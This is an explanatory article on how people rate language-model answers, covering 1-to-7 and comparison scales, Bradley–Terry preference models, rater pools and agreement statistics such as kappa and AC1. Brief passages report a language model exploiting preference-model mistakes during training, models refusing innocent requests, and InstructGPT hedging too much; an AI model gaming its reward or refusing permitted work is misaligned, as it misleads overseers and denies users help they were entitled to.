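# Rating language-model outputs from 1 to 7: validity, number of raters, and whether preference models generalise to new raters

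## What does it mean to rate a model's answer from 1 to 7?

Language models such as ChatGPT write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Most prompts, such as a request for a short story about a frog, have no single correct answer, so the companies that build these models pay people to judge the answers. These people are called raters, though research papers also call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. The raters whose judgments enter one dataset or evaluation make up its rater pool, and pools vary widely in size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. More than 6,400 people contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA.

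Developers use the judgments to compare models, often by win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to another's. They also use the judgments to train a preference model (many papers call it a reward model), which predicts what raters would like. These predictions then replace raters' judgments while the language model trains. In the InstructGPT project, one small pool of raters supplied the training data and did the main evaluations.

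### Three ways to judge an answer

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source.

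A rater can score each answer separately, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The Zuma answer might get a 1 and the Ramaphosa answer a 6, losing a point for padding. Or the rater can choose the better answer, here the Ramaphosa one, which gives a pairwise preference. If there are more than two answers, the rater can also rank them. With two more answers, a refusal and a reply giving only Ramaphosa's name, a rater might rank the bare name first, the padded answer second, the refusal third and the Zuma answer last. That ranking contains six pairwise preferences, one for every pair of answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36, so ranking is a quick way to collect many preferences.

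A choice between two answers doesn't show how good either one is. If the second model had named Nelson Mandela, both answers would have been wrong, but the rater could still have picked one, and the data would look the same. Scores of 1 and 2 would have shown that both were bad. Lambert warns in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen.

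Scores also lose information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score each answer in a pair on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities, then mark which answer they preferred and how strongly. Raters could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. The gap in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Yet when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that a direct choice picks up differences too fine for a five-point scale. Part of the 45.5% is probably chance, because three raters choosing at random between two answers would all pick the same one a quarter of the time.

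### What Likert introduced, and what the name now covers

Papers on language models usually call the 1 to 7 rating a Likert scale, after Rensis Likert, an American social scientist who wanted a simpler way to measure attitudes. Louis Thurstone's existing method required experts to first assign a value to every statement in a questionnaire. In 1932 Likert removed this step. Respondents reacted to a series of statements on five levels, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", and Likert numbered the levels and combined the numbers. He analysed only the combined score, not the individual questions, according to *Analyzing Likert Data* (2012), a short guide for researchers in agricultural extension.

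In the guide's example about eating habits, respondents mark their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5. The statements include eating healthy foods regularly and considering the fat content of a meal. Each person's total, between 5 and 25, is the Likert scale, and each statement is an item in it. Adding up the items reduces the effect of errors, such as misreading a statement or hesitating between two levels and taking the higher one. Errors on different items go in different directions and partly cancel, which is why *Likert-Type Scale* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, describes the composite as more reliable than any single item. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the error in an average of five items is 1/√5, or about 45%, of the error in one item.

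A 1 to 7 rating of a model's answer is a single item, and it does not measure agreement with a statement. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, asked raters for one score for "overall quality". A Likert scale in the original sense would give raters several statements to agree or disagree with, such as that the answer is accurate, that it deals with the question, that it is no longer than it needs to be, and that a reader could act on it. The researcher would then add up the replies. With a single item, each rater combines these qualities privately, using their own weights. One rater takes one point off the Ramaphosa answer for its padding and another takes off three, and the researcher cannot tell from the scores why they differ. Calling the single item a Likert scale does little harm as long as nobody assumes it is as reliable as a composite. Statisticians also dispute whether anyone should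 average such single scores.

The name "Likert scale" causes more trouble because researchers also use it for comparisons. Lambert, for example, applies it to a question about how much better answer A is than answer B. The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no neutral option. Three to five raters judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three marks that agreed best and rounded the result. Marks of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0, so this split vote produces a neutral label that no rater could have given. The final labels therefore have seven points, from −3 to 3.

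Raters use one seven-point scale to score a single answer, as in InstructGPT, and another to compare two answers. The numbers on the two scales aren't equivalent. On the single-answer scale, a 7 means that the answer is excellent, and the middle is for mediocre answers. On the comparison scale, the top mark means that one answer is much better than the other, so a passable answer can earn it against a terrible one. The middle of that scale means a tie, even if both answers are brilliant.

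### From preferences to a preference model

Developers usually build a preference model from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which produces the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The resulting model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. These scores are meaningless until training brings them into line with the raters' choices, which requires a rule relating scores to choices.

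The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which people also use to rank sports teams from their results. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 point more than the Zuma answer. The function then equals 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368 = 0.731, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a 2-point lead gives 88%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%.

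The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100. Liu and colleagues point out that, for this reason, no amount of pairwise data can determine the absolute level of the scores. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that answers written by the raters averaged 0. A preference model's score of 5 therefore does not correspond to a 5 on the 1 to 7 scale.

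During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose Ramaphosa and the model scored both answers equally, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the model had Ramaphosa ahead by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it had Zuma ahead by 1. The training procedure gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. Pairs that the model ranked wrongly affect the adjustment most, because the size of each pair's push equals the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater rejected. Here that probability is 0.73 if Zuma was ahead by 1 and 0.27 if Ramaphosa was.

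Preferences taken from the same ranking are not independent evidence. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers per prompt. When they shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the preference model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training data too closely and predicting new comparisons worse. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this.

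The 73% in the worked example could describe a pool in which 73 of 100 raters firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, or a pool of identical raters who all waver and pick A about three times in four. The formula treats the two cases alike, but the difference matters when predicting what new raters will prefer. If raters firmly disagree, the right prediction depends on who the new raters are.

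Developers can also train a model to predict the scores that raters gave, penalising the squared error. Wang and colleagues compared this with training on choices between answers, using the same prompts and answers for both. They tested the resulting preference models on a public benchmark that involves picking the better of two answers. Training on helpfulness scores gave 93.0% accuracy. Training on choices alone gave 91.5%, rising to 92.7% when strong preferences counted for more than slight ones. Combining scores and choices gave 94.1%. These results suggest that the form of judgment matters little for training, although discarding the strength of preferences, which Lambert describes as common practice, seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

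Developers then use the finished preference model to train the language model, which has usually already learned to imitate answers written by people. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, and the preference model scores it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. No person judges the answers at this stage, which for InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model can therefore learn to exploit any mistake in the preference model, because an answer that scores well for a bad reason earns the same reward as a good one.

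To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty for an answer is a constant, β, times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. An answer that is now ten times as probable as it was at the start has a penalty of 2.3β, so it has to score at least that much higher to be worth the change. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate preference model and trains the language model directly on the same raters' choices.

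### Reliability, validity and held-out raters

Suppose someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute, and it reads 75.0, 75.1 and 75.0. The scale has high reliability, meaning that repeated measurements give nearly the same result, but poor validity, meaning that it doesn't accurately measure what it is meant to measure. More readings from the same scale won't reveal the error, but a comparison with something else, such as a known weight, can. A different scale might read 64, then 76, then 70 for the same person. Its single readings are unreliable, though the average of many could be right.

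Validity also depends on what the measurement is used for. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kilograms too heavy can still track weight change during a diet, but even an accurate scale is a poor measure of fitness.

Ratings of model outputs can fail in the same ways. If a rater gives an answer a 6 on Monday and a 3 on Friday, the rating is unreliable. If every rater gives a 6 to a fluent, confident answer that is false, the ratings are highly reliable but a bad measure of helpfulness. Some raters also score everything higher than others do, like the scale that reads heavy. This rater offset distorts a comparison when different people score the two answers, but it cancels out when one person scores both.

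Good results from a preference model, or from a language model trained with one, may not carry over to new data. Papers use the term "held-out" for several kinds of new data. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, refer to both held-out customers, who wrote prompts, and held-out labelers, who judged answers.

| What is new in the test | Prompts | People who wrote the prompts | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
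| New prompts | New | Same as in training | Same as in training |
| Prompts from new users | New | New | Same as in training |
| Held-out raters | Either | Either | New |

A test that changes only the prompts is easy, because one customer's prompts tend to resemble each other. A business that generates product descriptions may send the same request hundreds of times, changing only the product. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and divided their data by user, so that nobody who wrote a training prompt also wrote a test prompt. This guards against a model that has merely learned its customers' habits, but not against one that has learned the habits of its 40 raters, if the same 40 then grade the test.

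Only held-out raters can show whether results generalise beyond the training raters, the people whose judgments went into training. Held-out raters produced none of the training data, and their judgments are used only for testing. Researchers can measure how often these new raters prefer the trained language model's outputs (its win rate) and how accurately the preference model predicts which of two outputs they will choose. A good win rate is easier to get, because when one model is far better than another, almost any rater will notice, including raters whose closer calls the preference model gets wrong.

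## How are the ratings collected?

InstructGPT's raters worked on a website, and Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of it. In their example, the prompt is a request to summarise a news article, and the rater judges several summaries about parrots. According to one summary, researchers found that parrots understand numbers up to six, and according to another, parrots easily imitate human speech.

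### One task, from prompt to ranking

The rater first reads the prompt and works out what the user wants. This is easy for "Write a story about a wise frog", but some prompts contain no instruction. For example, a user might type a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", then one more review with nothing after it. The rater has to infer that the user wants the missing word. Raters can skip a prompt if the task is very unclear.

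The site then presents the answers one at a time. For each answer, the rater picks a score for overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answers yes-or-no questions, of which Ouyang and colleagues list eleven. Four are about whether the answer does its job:

- Does it fail to follow the instruction?
- Is it inappropriate for a customer assistant?
- Does it make things up?
- Does it meet any explicit constraint, such as a limit of two paragraphs?

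Another five cover sexual content, violent content, harmful advice, insults to a protected group, and encouraging (or failing to discourage) violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. The last two are whether the answer expresses an opinion and whether it expresses a moral judgment. Earlier in the project, raters also had to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped that question because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text.

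After scoring every answer, the rater ranks them by moving them from a pile into slots that run from best to worst. Two answers can share a slot, and Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The ranking is probably not independent of the scores, because a rater who has just given one answer a 6 and another a 4 is unlikely to rank the second above the first.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the preference model on the rankings, not on the 1 to 7 scores. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each answer pairs with K − 1 others and K(K − 1) counts every pair twice. Five summaries therefore give 10 pairs, or nine if the rater ties two of them, since ties were dropped.

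Shuffling these pairs caused overfitting because the pairs overlap. Each of the five summaries appears in four of the ten pairs, so training on shuffled pairs adjusts the model to the same summary four separate times. Processing all ten pairs in one step avoids this repetition and takes less compute, because the model scores each summary once and reuses the score in all four pairs. Ouyang and colleagues then divided the penalty by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine answers and 36 pairs doesn't outweigh one with four answers and six pairs.

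### Helpful, truthful and harmless

For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and defined each term.

A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. If the prompt is too confusing, it asks for clarification. It also doesn't assume that the user is American, for example by taking "football" to mean American football.

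A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. For example, a summary should not add details that are missing from the article. In one of the team's examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer because she never went to jail, and the answer should say so.

A harmless answer does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Raters were told to mark down abusive language, bad real-world advice, and unrequested sexual or violent content.

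These aims can conflict, so the team also wrote a rule for choosing between them. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. Raters should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. A parrot summary that explains the research well but gets a minor detail wrong could therefore be rated above an accurate one that leaves out the main finding. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

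All of this helps a rater rank answers, but it is less useful for choosing a number because it doesn't distinguish a 4 from a 5, and the website labelled only the two ends of the scale. The same project gave more guidance for another seven-point scale, used in a test of toxic language. Raters scored how plausibly an output continued the start of a sentence. On this scale, 1 meant not at all plausible, 4 meant somewhat plausible but with a surprising error, and 7 meant excellent. The team told raters that they could use 7 "pretty liberally" because a given opening has many good continuations. An instruction like that can raise the average score without any change in the outputs.

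### The change of priority

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness while producing the training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

Suppose a user asks for an article claiming that a common vaccine causes blindness. One model writes a persuasive article, and another declines and explains that the claim is false. Raters should rank the article higher under the training instructions, but lower under the evaluation instructions because it is false and could do serious harm.

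Ouyang and colleagues explain that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left the resulting design questions, such as how to stop a model from refusing innocent requests too, for later work. They therefore trained the preference model to one standard and graded the language model by another.

This probably made little difference for most prompts. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and another 11% asked for ideas, so helpfulness and harmlessness would seldom conflict. Most of the harms on the yes-or-no list were too rare in the evaluation for the team to find significant differences between models. The change matters more when users ask for something harmful. When the team explicitly requested toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than those of GPT-3,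 the older model OpenAI built it from. Training that rewards doing as the user asks would be expected to have this result, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this made InstructGPT hedge too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unknown factors to predict the outcome accurately.

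### Which results used the scores

InstructGPT's best-known result is a win rate. Raters preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 ± 3% of the time. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the ± gives a 95% confidence interval.) Adding text before each request to help GPT-3 follow instructions lowered InstructGPT's win rate to 71 ± 4%. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3.

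The yes-or-no questions measure how often each model makes a particular mistake, which a win rate does not. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its outputs and GPT-3 in 41%.

Ouyang and colleagues report the 1 to 7 scores in a comparison with two copies of GPT-3, one trained on FLAN and the other on T0, which are collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Each copy was trained on about a million examples. In a chart of the average scores, both copies are above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 plus the helpful introductory text, and below a model that had only learned to imitate answers written by raters. The text does not give these scores as numbers, but it does give win rates from the same comparison. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and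 to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time.

A win rate doesn't show the size of a gap, so exact scores would have helped here. Against the imitation model, the T0 model had a win rate of 26.8% and the FLAN model 29.8%, yet Ouyang and colleagues describe both as only "slightly worse" than it. The description and the win rates are compatible, because a model whose answers were always slightly worse than its rival's would have a win rate of zero.

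### Seven-point scales with written anchors

OpenAI used seven-point scores in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a study of models that summarise Reddit posts, but collected the training data as comparisons. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

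The researchers used the seven-point scores only for evaluation. Raters gave each summary four of these scores, and the researchers supplied written descriptions, or anchors, for 1, 4 and 7.

| Quality | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Completely wrong, made up, or the exact opposite of the post | At least one substantial statement that is missing from the post or contradicts it | No incorrect statements or misleading implications |
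| Coverage | No information relevant to the post | Lacks at least one important piece of information | All the important information |
| Overall quality | Terrible | An okay representation of the post, but with room for significant improvement | Excellent |

Raters also saw example summaries that the researchers had scored, with explanations. This is much more guidance than "1 = worst, 7 = best", but a 4 still means different things on different scales. A 4 for accuracy requires a substantial error, whereas a 4 for overall quality can go to a summary that is merely uninspired. On the accuracy scale, a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score 5 at most. Since a 7 required a summary with no errors, it was unclear when to give a 6, and the researchers had to refer confused raters to a list of frequently asked questions.

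Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries from their largest model trained on human feedback got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time. This compares with 20% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate people's summaries, and 23% for summaries written by Reddit users. The feedback model also scored higher than the imitation model on the other three qualities, with the biggest gain in coverage.

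Single scores can be more practical than comparisons when summaries differ in length. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, where the models wrote summaries about half as long as those from models trained on news. In a direct comparison, raters would have had to decide how much to value brevity. The researchers instead had them score each summary separately, then compared the scores of summaries of similar length. They also changed the instructions, asking raters to care less about smooth sentences because the news summaries written by people had started out as bullet points. Scores for news and Reddit summaries are therefore on slightly different scales.

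### How HelpSteer combines scores and choices

In both OpenAI projects, usually only one rater judged each comparison. Stiennon and colleagues wanted as many comparisons as possible for their money, and Ouyang and colleagues also cite cost. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more raters scored the answer. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt, one after the other, because early trials suggested that this kept the scores in proportion to each other.

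The project used about 1,000 raters in the United States. NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of the ratings. They removed raters who often disagreed with others, kept the three ratings of each answer that agreed most closely, and dropped prompts on which raters still disagreed widely. The published ratings therefore agree with each other more than the full set did.

Researchers can use separate scores to see what goes into the overall one. In Wang and colleagues' data, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. These raters treated helpfulness and correctness as nearly the same thing and gave little credit for length. In the older HelpSteer dataset, where the models were weaker and the answers about a third as long, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.26.

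Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) scored two answers on five scales from 1 to 5, ticked boxes for specific faults, and justified each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other answer. Then they chose the better answer and explained the choice. Every point on the scales had a written description. For helpfulness, a 5 meant the answer was completely in the spirit of the request, a 3 meant it helped but missed the overall goal in some way, and a 1 meant it was no use at all.

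The guidelines also tied the choice to the scores. If the two helpfulness scores were no more than a point apart, the rater should call one answer "slightly better". A gap of one to two points meant "better", and a gap of two or more meant "much better". The scores and choices will therefore agree partly because raters followed the rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. NVIDIA based the guidelines on those for HelpSteer2-Preference, where Wang and colleagues found the 0.90 correlation between score gaps and preferences. A similar instruction may have contributed to that figure.

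Raters were to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to use length only to decide between otherwise equal answers. They also had to consider how serious errors were, not just how many there were. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while another gives the right date and city but names England. Raters should prefer the first answer, even though it has more mistakes, because it correctly names the winner.

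NVIDIA told raters to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the difficult trade-off between helpfulness and harm seen in InstructGPT rarely arises in this dataset. A preference model trained on these judgments learns little about what raters would want in such cases.

Even with detailed guidelines, groups of raters used the scale differently. Raters managed by the company Scale AI, who judged the general, science and coding prompts, tended to call one answer "better". Raters managed by another company, Translated, judged the prompts in other languages and more often chose "slightly better". NVIDIA's researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, but the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

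### What companies disclosed in 2026

Researchers outside the large AI companies still describe their procedures in detail. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, participants compared two answers on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They were asked for their overall preference, and the instructions did not present a more personalised answer as better.

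Long answers need a more elaborate rating procedure. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters had to choose between two research reports, with no ties allowed. They first noted what the user needed, then read each report in full without comparing them. On a second reading, they compared the reports, judged them on four qualities and gave a reason for their choice. This procedure was meant to stop raters from choosing after skimming a few paragraphs.

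The companies behind the leading models reveal much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a short section on crowd workers, which lists their tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" and otherwise covers fair pay and working conditions. It does not give the number of workers, the scale they use or their instructions. "Preference selection" suggests that they choose between answers, but Anthropic could also be collecting scores.

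In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes part of the training data as information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI used the same wording in an August 2026 document about two versions of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The phrase covers everything from a customer's conversation to a paid rater's ranking, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone still scores answers from 1 to 7.

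Earlier disclosures were also brief. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had disclosed using more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta gave only a combined total of 10 million examples, which included other kinds of training data.

Companies can also learn preferences from their customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which version of the model handles each request. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include how often users switch models and which responses they prefer. These users know what they wanted from the answer, while InstructGPT's raters had to guess what users wanted. But they have no shared definition of a good answer and no instructions on how to weigh a pleasant answer against a true one.

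## How often do raters agree, and what does the figure mean?

The simplest measure of reliability for pairwise preferences is the agreement rate, which is how often two people who judged the same pair of answers preferred the same one. People choosing at random would agree half the time.

Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among their training raters, who had passed a screening test, and among held-out raters from the same vendors, who had not taken it. In the summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues judged some pairs themselves, so they could compare raters with researchers and researchers with one another. They left out pairs on which either of the two people being compared had no preference. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers also compared their own choices with crowdworkers' choices on about 320 pairs of chatbot answers.

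Two newer datasets relied on specialists. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 people with at least a master's degree compared AI-written research reports, and three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs. For *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark of AI travel planning, 203 professional travel planners compared itineraries for places they knew. Three planners judged each of the 1,468 pairs and could reject both itineraries.

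| People compared | What they judged | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters with each other | Answers to customers' prompts | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT's held-out raters with each other | Answers to customers' prompts | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| OpenAI's researchers with each other | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73 ± 4% |
| OpenAI's raters with its researchers | Summaries of Reddit posts | 77 ± 2% |
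| Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | Chatbot answers | About 63% |
| Experts with each other | Research reports | 71.4% |
| Travel planners with each other | Itineraries | 71.7% |

The margins of error in the table are 95% confidence intervals for Ouyang and colleagues but one standard error for Stiennon and colleagues. The 95% interval for agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers therefore runs from about 65% to 81%, which is too wide to show that raters really agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

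The gap in agreement between InstructGPT's two groups of raters is too large for chance to explain. It is surprising that the group that skipped the screening test agreed with each other more often, because the test partly measured agreement with the researchers. But a slightly easier set of pairs could have produced the same gap.

### What raises agreement

Agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to judge. In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which one model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which set a model's summary against one by a Reddit user. A team could therefore raise its agreement rate by about 15 points by choosing easier pairs. The team behind the research reports chose harder ones. It kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns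 little about fine distinctions from a pair with an obvious winner. Its experts may have judged more carefully than people with a higher agreement rate on easier material.

Discussion and training raise agreement too. When OpenAI's researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. They trained new raters by telling them which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. These steps make ratings more reliable, but not necessarily more valid.

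Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and checked the quality of their writing rather than their choices. This may be why agreement was only about 63%, although open-ended conversations are probably also harder to judge than short summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with low agreement did not improve the preference model, which suggests that these raters were not simply careless. They also found that low-confidence choices were less useful for training than confident ones, but still worth including. A rater who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still provides some information, which is lost if that rater is removed. Some raters with low agreement may also have had different tastes, which is a reason to keep them if the model is meant to serve people like them.

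### Correcting for chance

Since random choices already produce 50% agreement, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters choose the left and right answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.726 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.45, for InstructGPT's training raters and about 0.55 for the held-out raters.

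For the research reports, the published kappa is 0.428, calculated with Fleiss' version for more than two raters. The travel planners agreed at almost the same rate, but their kappa was higher, at 0.504, because they could also reject both itineraries, which made agreement by chance less likely.

Kappa can be zero even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all judgments fall into one category. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. They agreed on 99.5% of them, yet kappa was 0.000. This happens if one annotator approves all 200 pairs and the other approves 199. Chance agreement is then 1 × 0.995, the same as observed agreement, so kappa's numerator (observed minus chance agreement) is zero.

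Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all judgments in one category. It equals 50% when the judgments are evenly divided, as with kappa, but approaches zero as they become lopsided. In the *PairPref* example, chance agreement falls to 0.5% and AC1 is 0.995. This high value doesn't show that the annotators would recognise a bad pair, because they saw almost none.

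Gwet's AC2 measures agreement between raters on ordered scales. It gives partial credit for near misses, so scores of 5 and 6 count as closer than 1 and 7. *Beyond Factual QA* (2026) uses it because ratings of AI outputs often bunch at one end of the scale. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to what a user knows, AC2 for ratings on a 1–5 scale ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, depending on what people were rating.

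Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count large gaps between scores more heavily than small ones. This made it suitable for *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), in which five experts scored AI analyses of financial reports and could leave some ratings blank. The scores varied more between raters than between analyses.

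Another measure of agreement between scores is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the answers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), it was only 0.49 to 0.55 for one person's scores, using a version that doesn't count it as disagreement when one rater scores consistently higher than another. By the standard formula, averaging three people's scores raises 0.49 to 3 × 0.49/(1 + 2 × 0.49), or about 0.74.

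These measures aren't interchangeable. In particular, a coefficient that gives partial credit can be high even when raters often prefer different answers.

### Agreement in Llama 2's evaluation

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, uses AC2. Raters saw a prompt and two answers in random order and judged which answer was better, with "better" defined as "helpful while also being safe and honest". They used a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "About the same" in the middle. The paper calls this a Likert scale, although it is a comparison scale. Three raters judged each pair, and the study used more than 4,000 prompts.

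Agreement between raters, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models they were comparing. It was near the bottom of that range when the largest Llama 2 model was compared with ChatGPT, winning 36% of comparisons, tying 31.5% and losing the rest. Agreement was near the top when a smaller Llama 2 model beat Falcon more than 75% of the time. The question and the scale were the same, so how evenly matched the models were probably explains much of the difference in agreement.

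Meta had earlier tried five raters per pair, which did not significantly change the results or the agreement between raters. Adding raters makes the average rating more stable, but it does not make any two raters more likely to agree.

Even if raters had agreed closely, Meta's results would still have depended on other choices in the test. For the main comparison, Meta gave ChatGPT the same standing instructions as Llama 2, to be helpful, respectful and honest. Without them, Llama 2's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. The prompts also included no coding or reasoning tasks, on which the models might have ranked differently.

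### Agreement after filtering

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.890. NVIDIA calculated it after keeping the three ratings for each pair that agreed best and dropping pairs where even those three differed by more than two points. Filtering like this can produce high agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters each flip a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping the three that agree best gives 100% agreement.

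NVIDIA's raters had six options and some pairs had only three raters, so the effect there would be smaller. But the weighting also raises the figure, because it penalises the square of the gap between two marks. Two raters who slightly prefer opposite answers therefore incur at most a ninth of the penalty for the widest possible disagreement. The 0.890 measures how consistent the published labels are, and is weak evidence of how often two raters would agree on a new pair.

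### How accurate could a preference model be?

A preference model can't predict every choice if raters disagree, because any prediction will be wrong for some of them. But the limit on its accuracy can be much higher than the agreement rate.

Suppose that a share p of the rater pool prefers the more popular answer in a pair. The best possible model always picks the more popular answer, so it predicts a random rater's choice correctly with probability p. Two random raters agree if both choose the popular answer, which has probability p², or both choose the other one, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate A is therefore

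A = p² + (1 − p)²

If every pair is equally contested, p is the same throughout and we can solve for it:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so A is 0.726. The square root of 2 × 0.726 − 1 is 0.672, so p, the chance that a rater takes the majority view, is (1 + 0.672) / 2 = 0.836. The best possible model therefore matches a rater's choice about 84% of the time. This is higher than the agreement rate because either of two raters can depart from the majority view, while a model that always follows the majority disagrees with a rater only when that rater departs from it.

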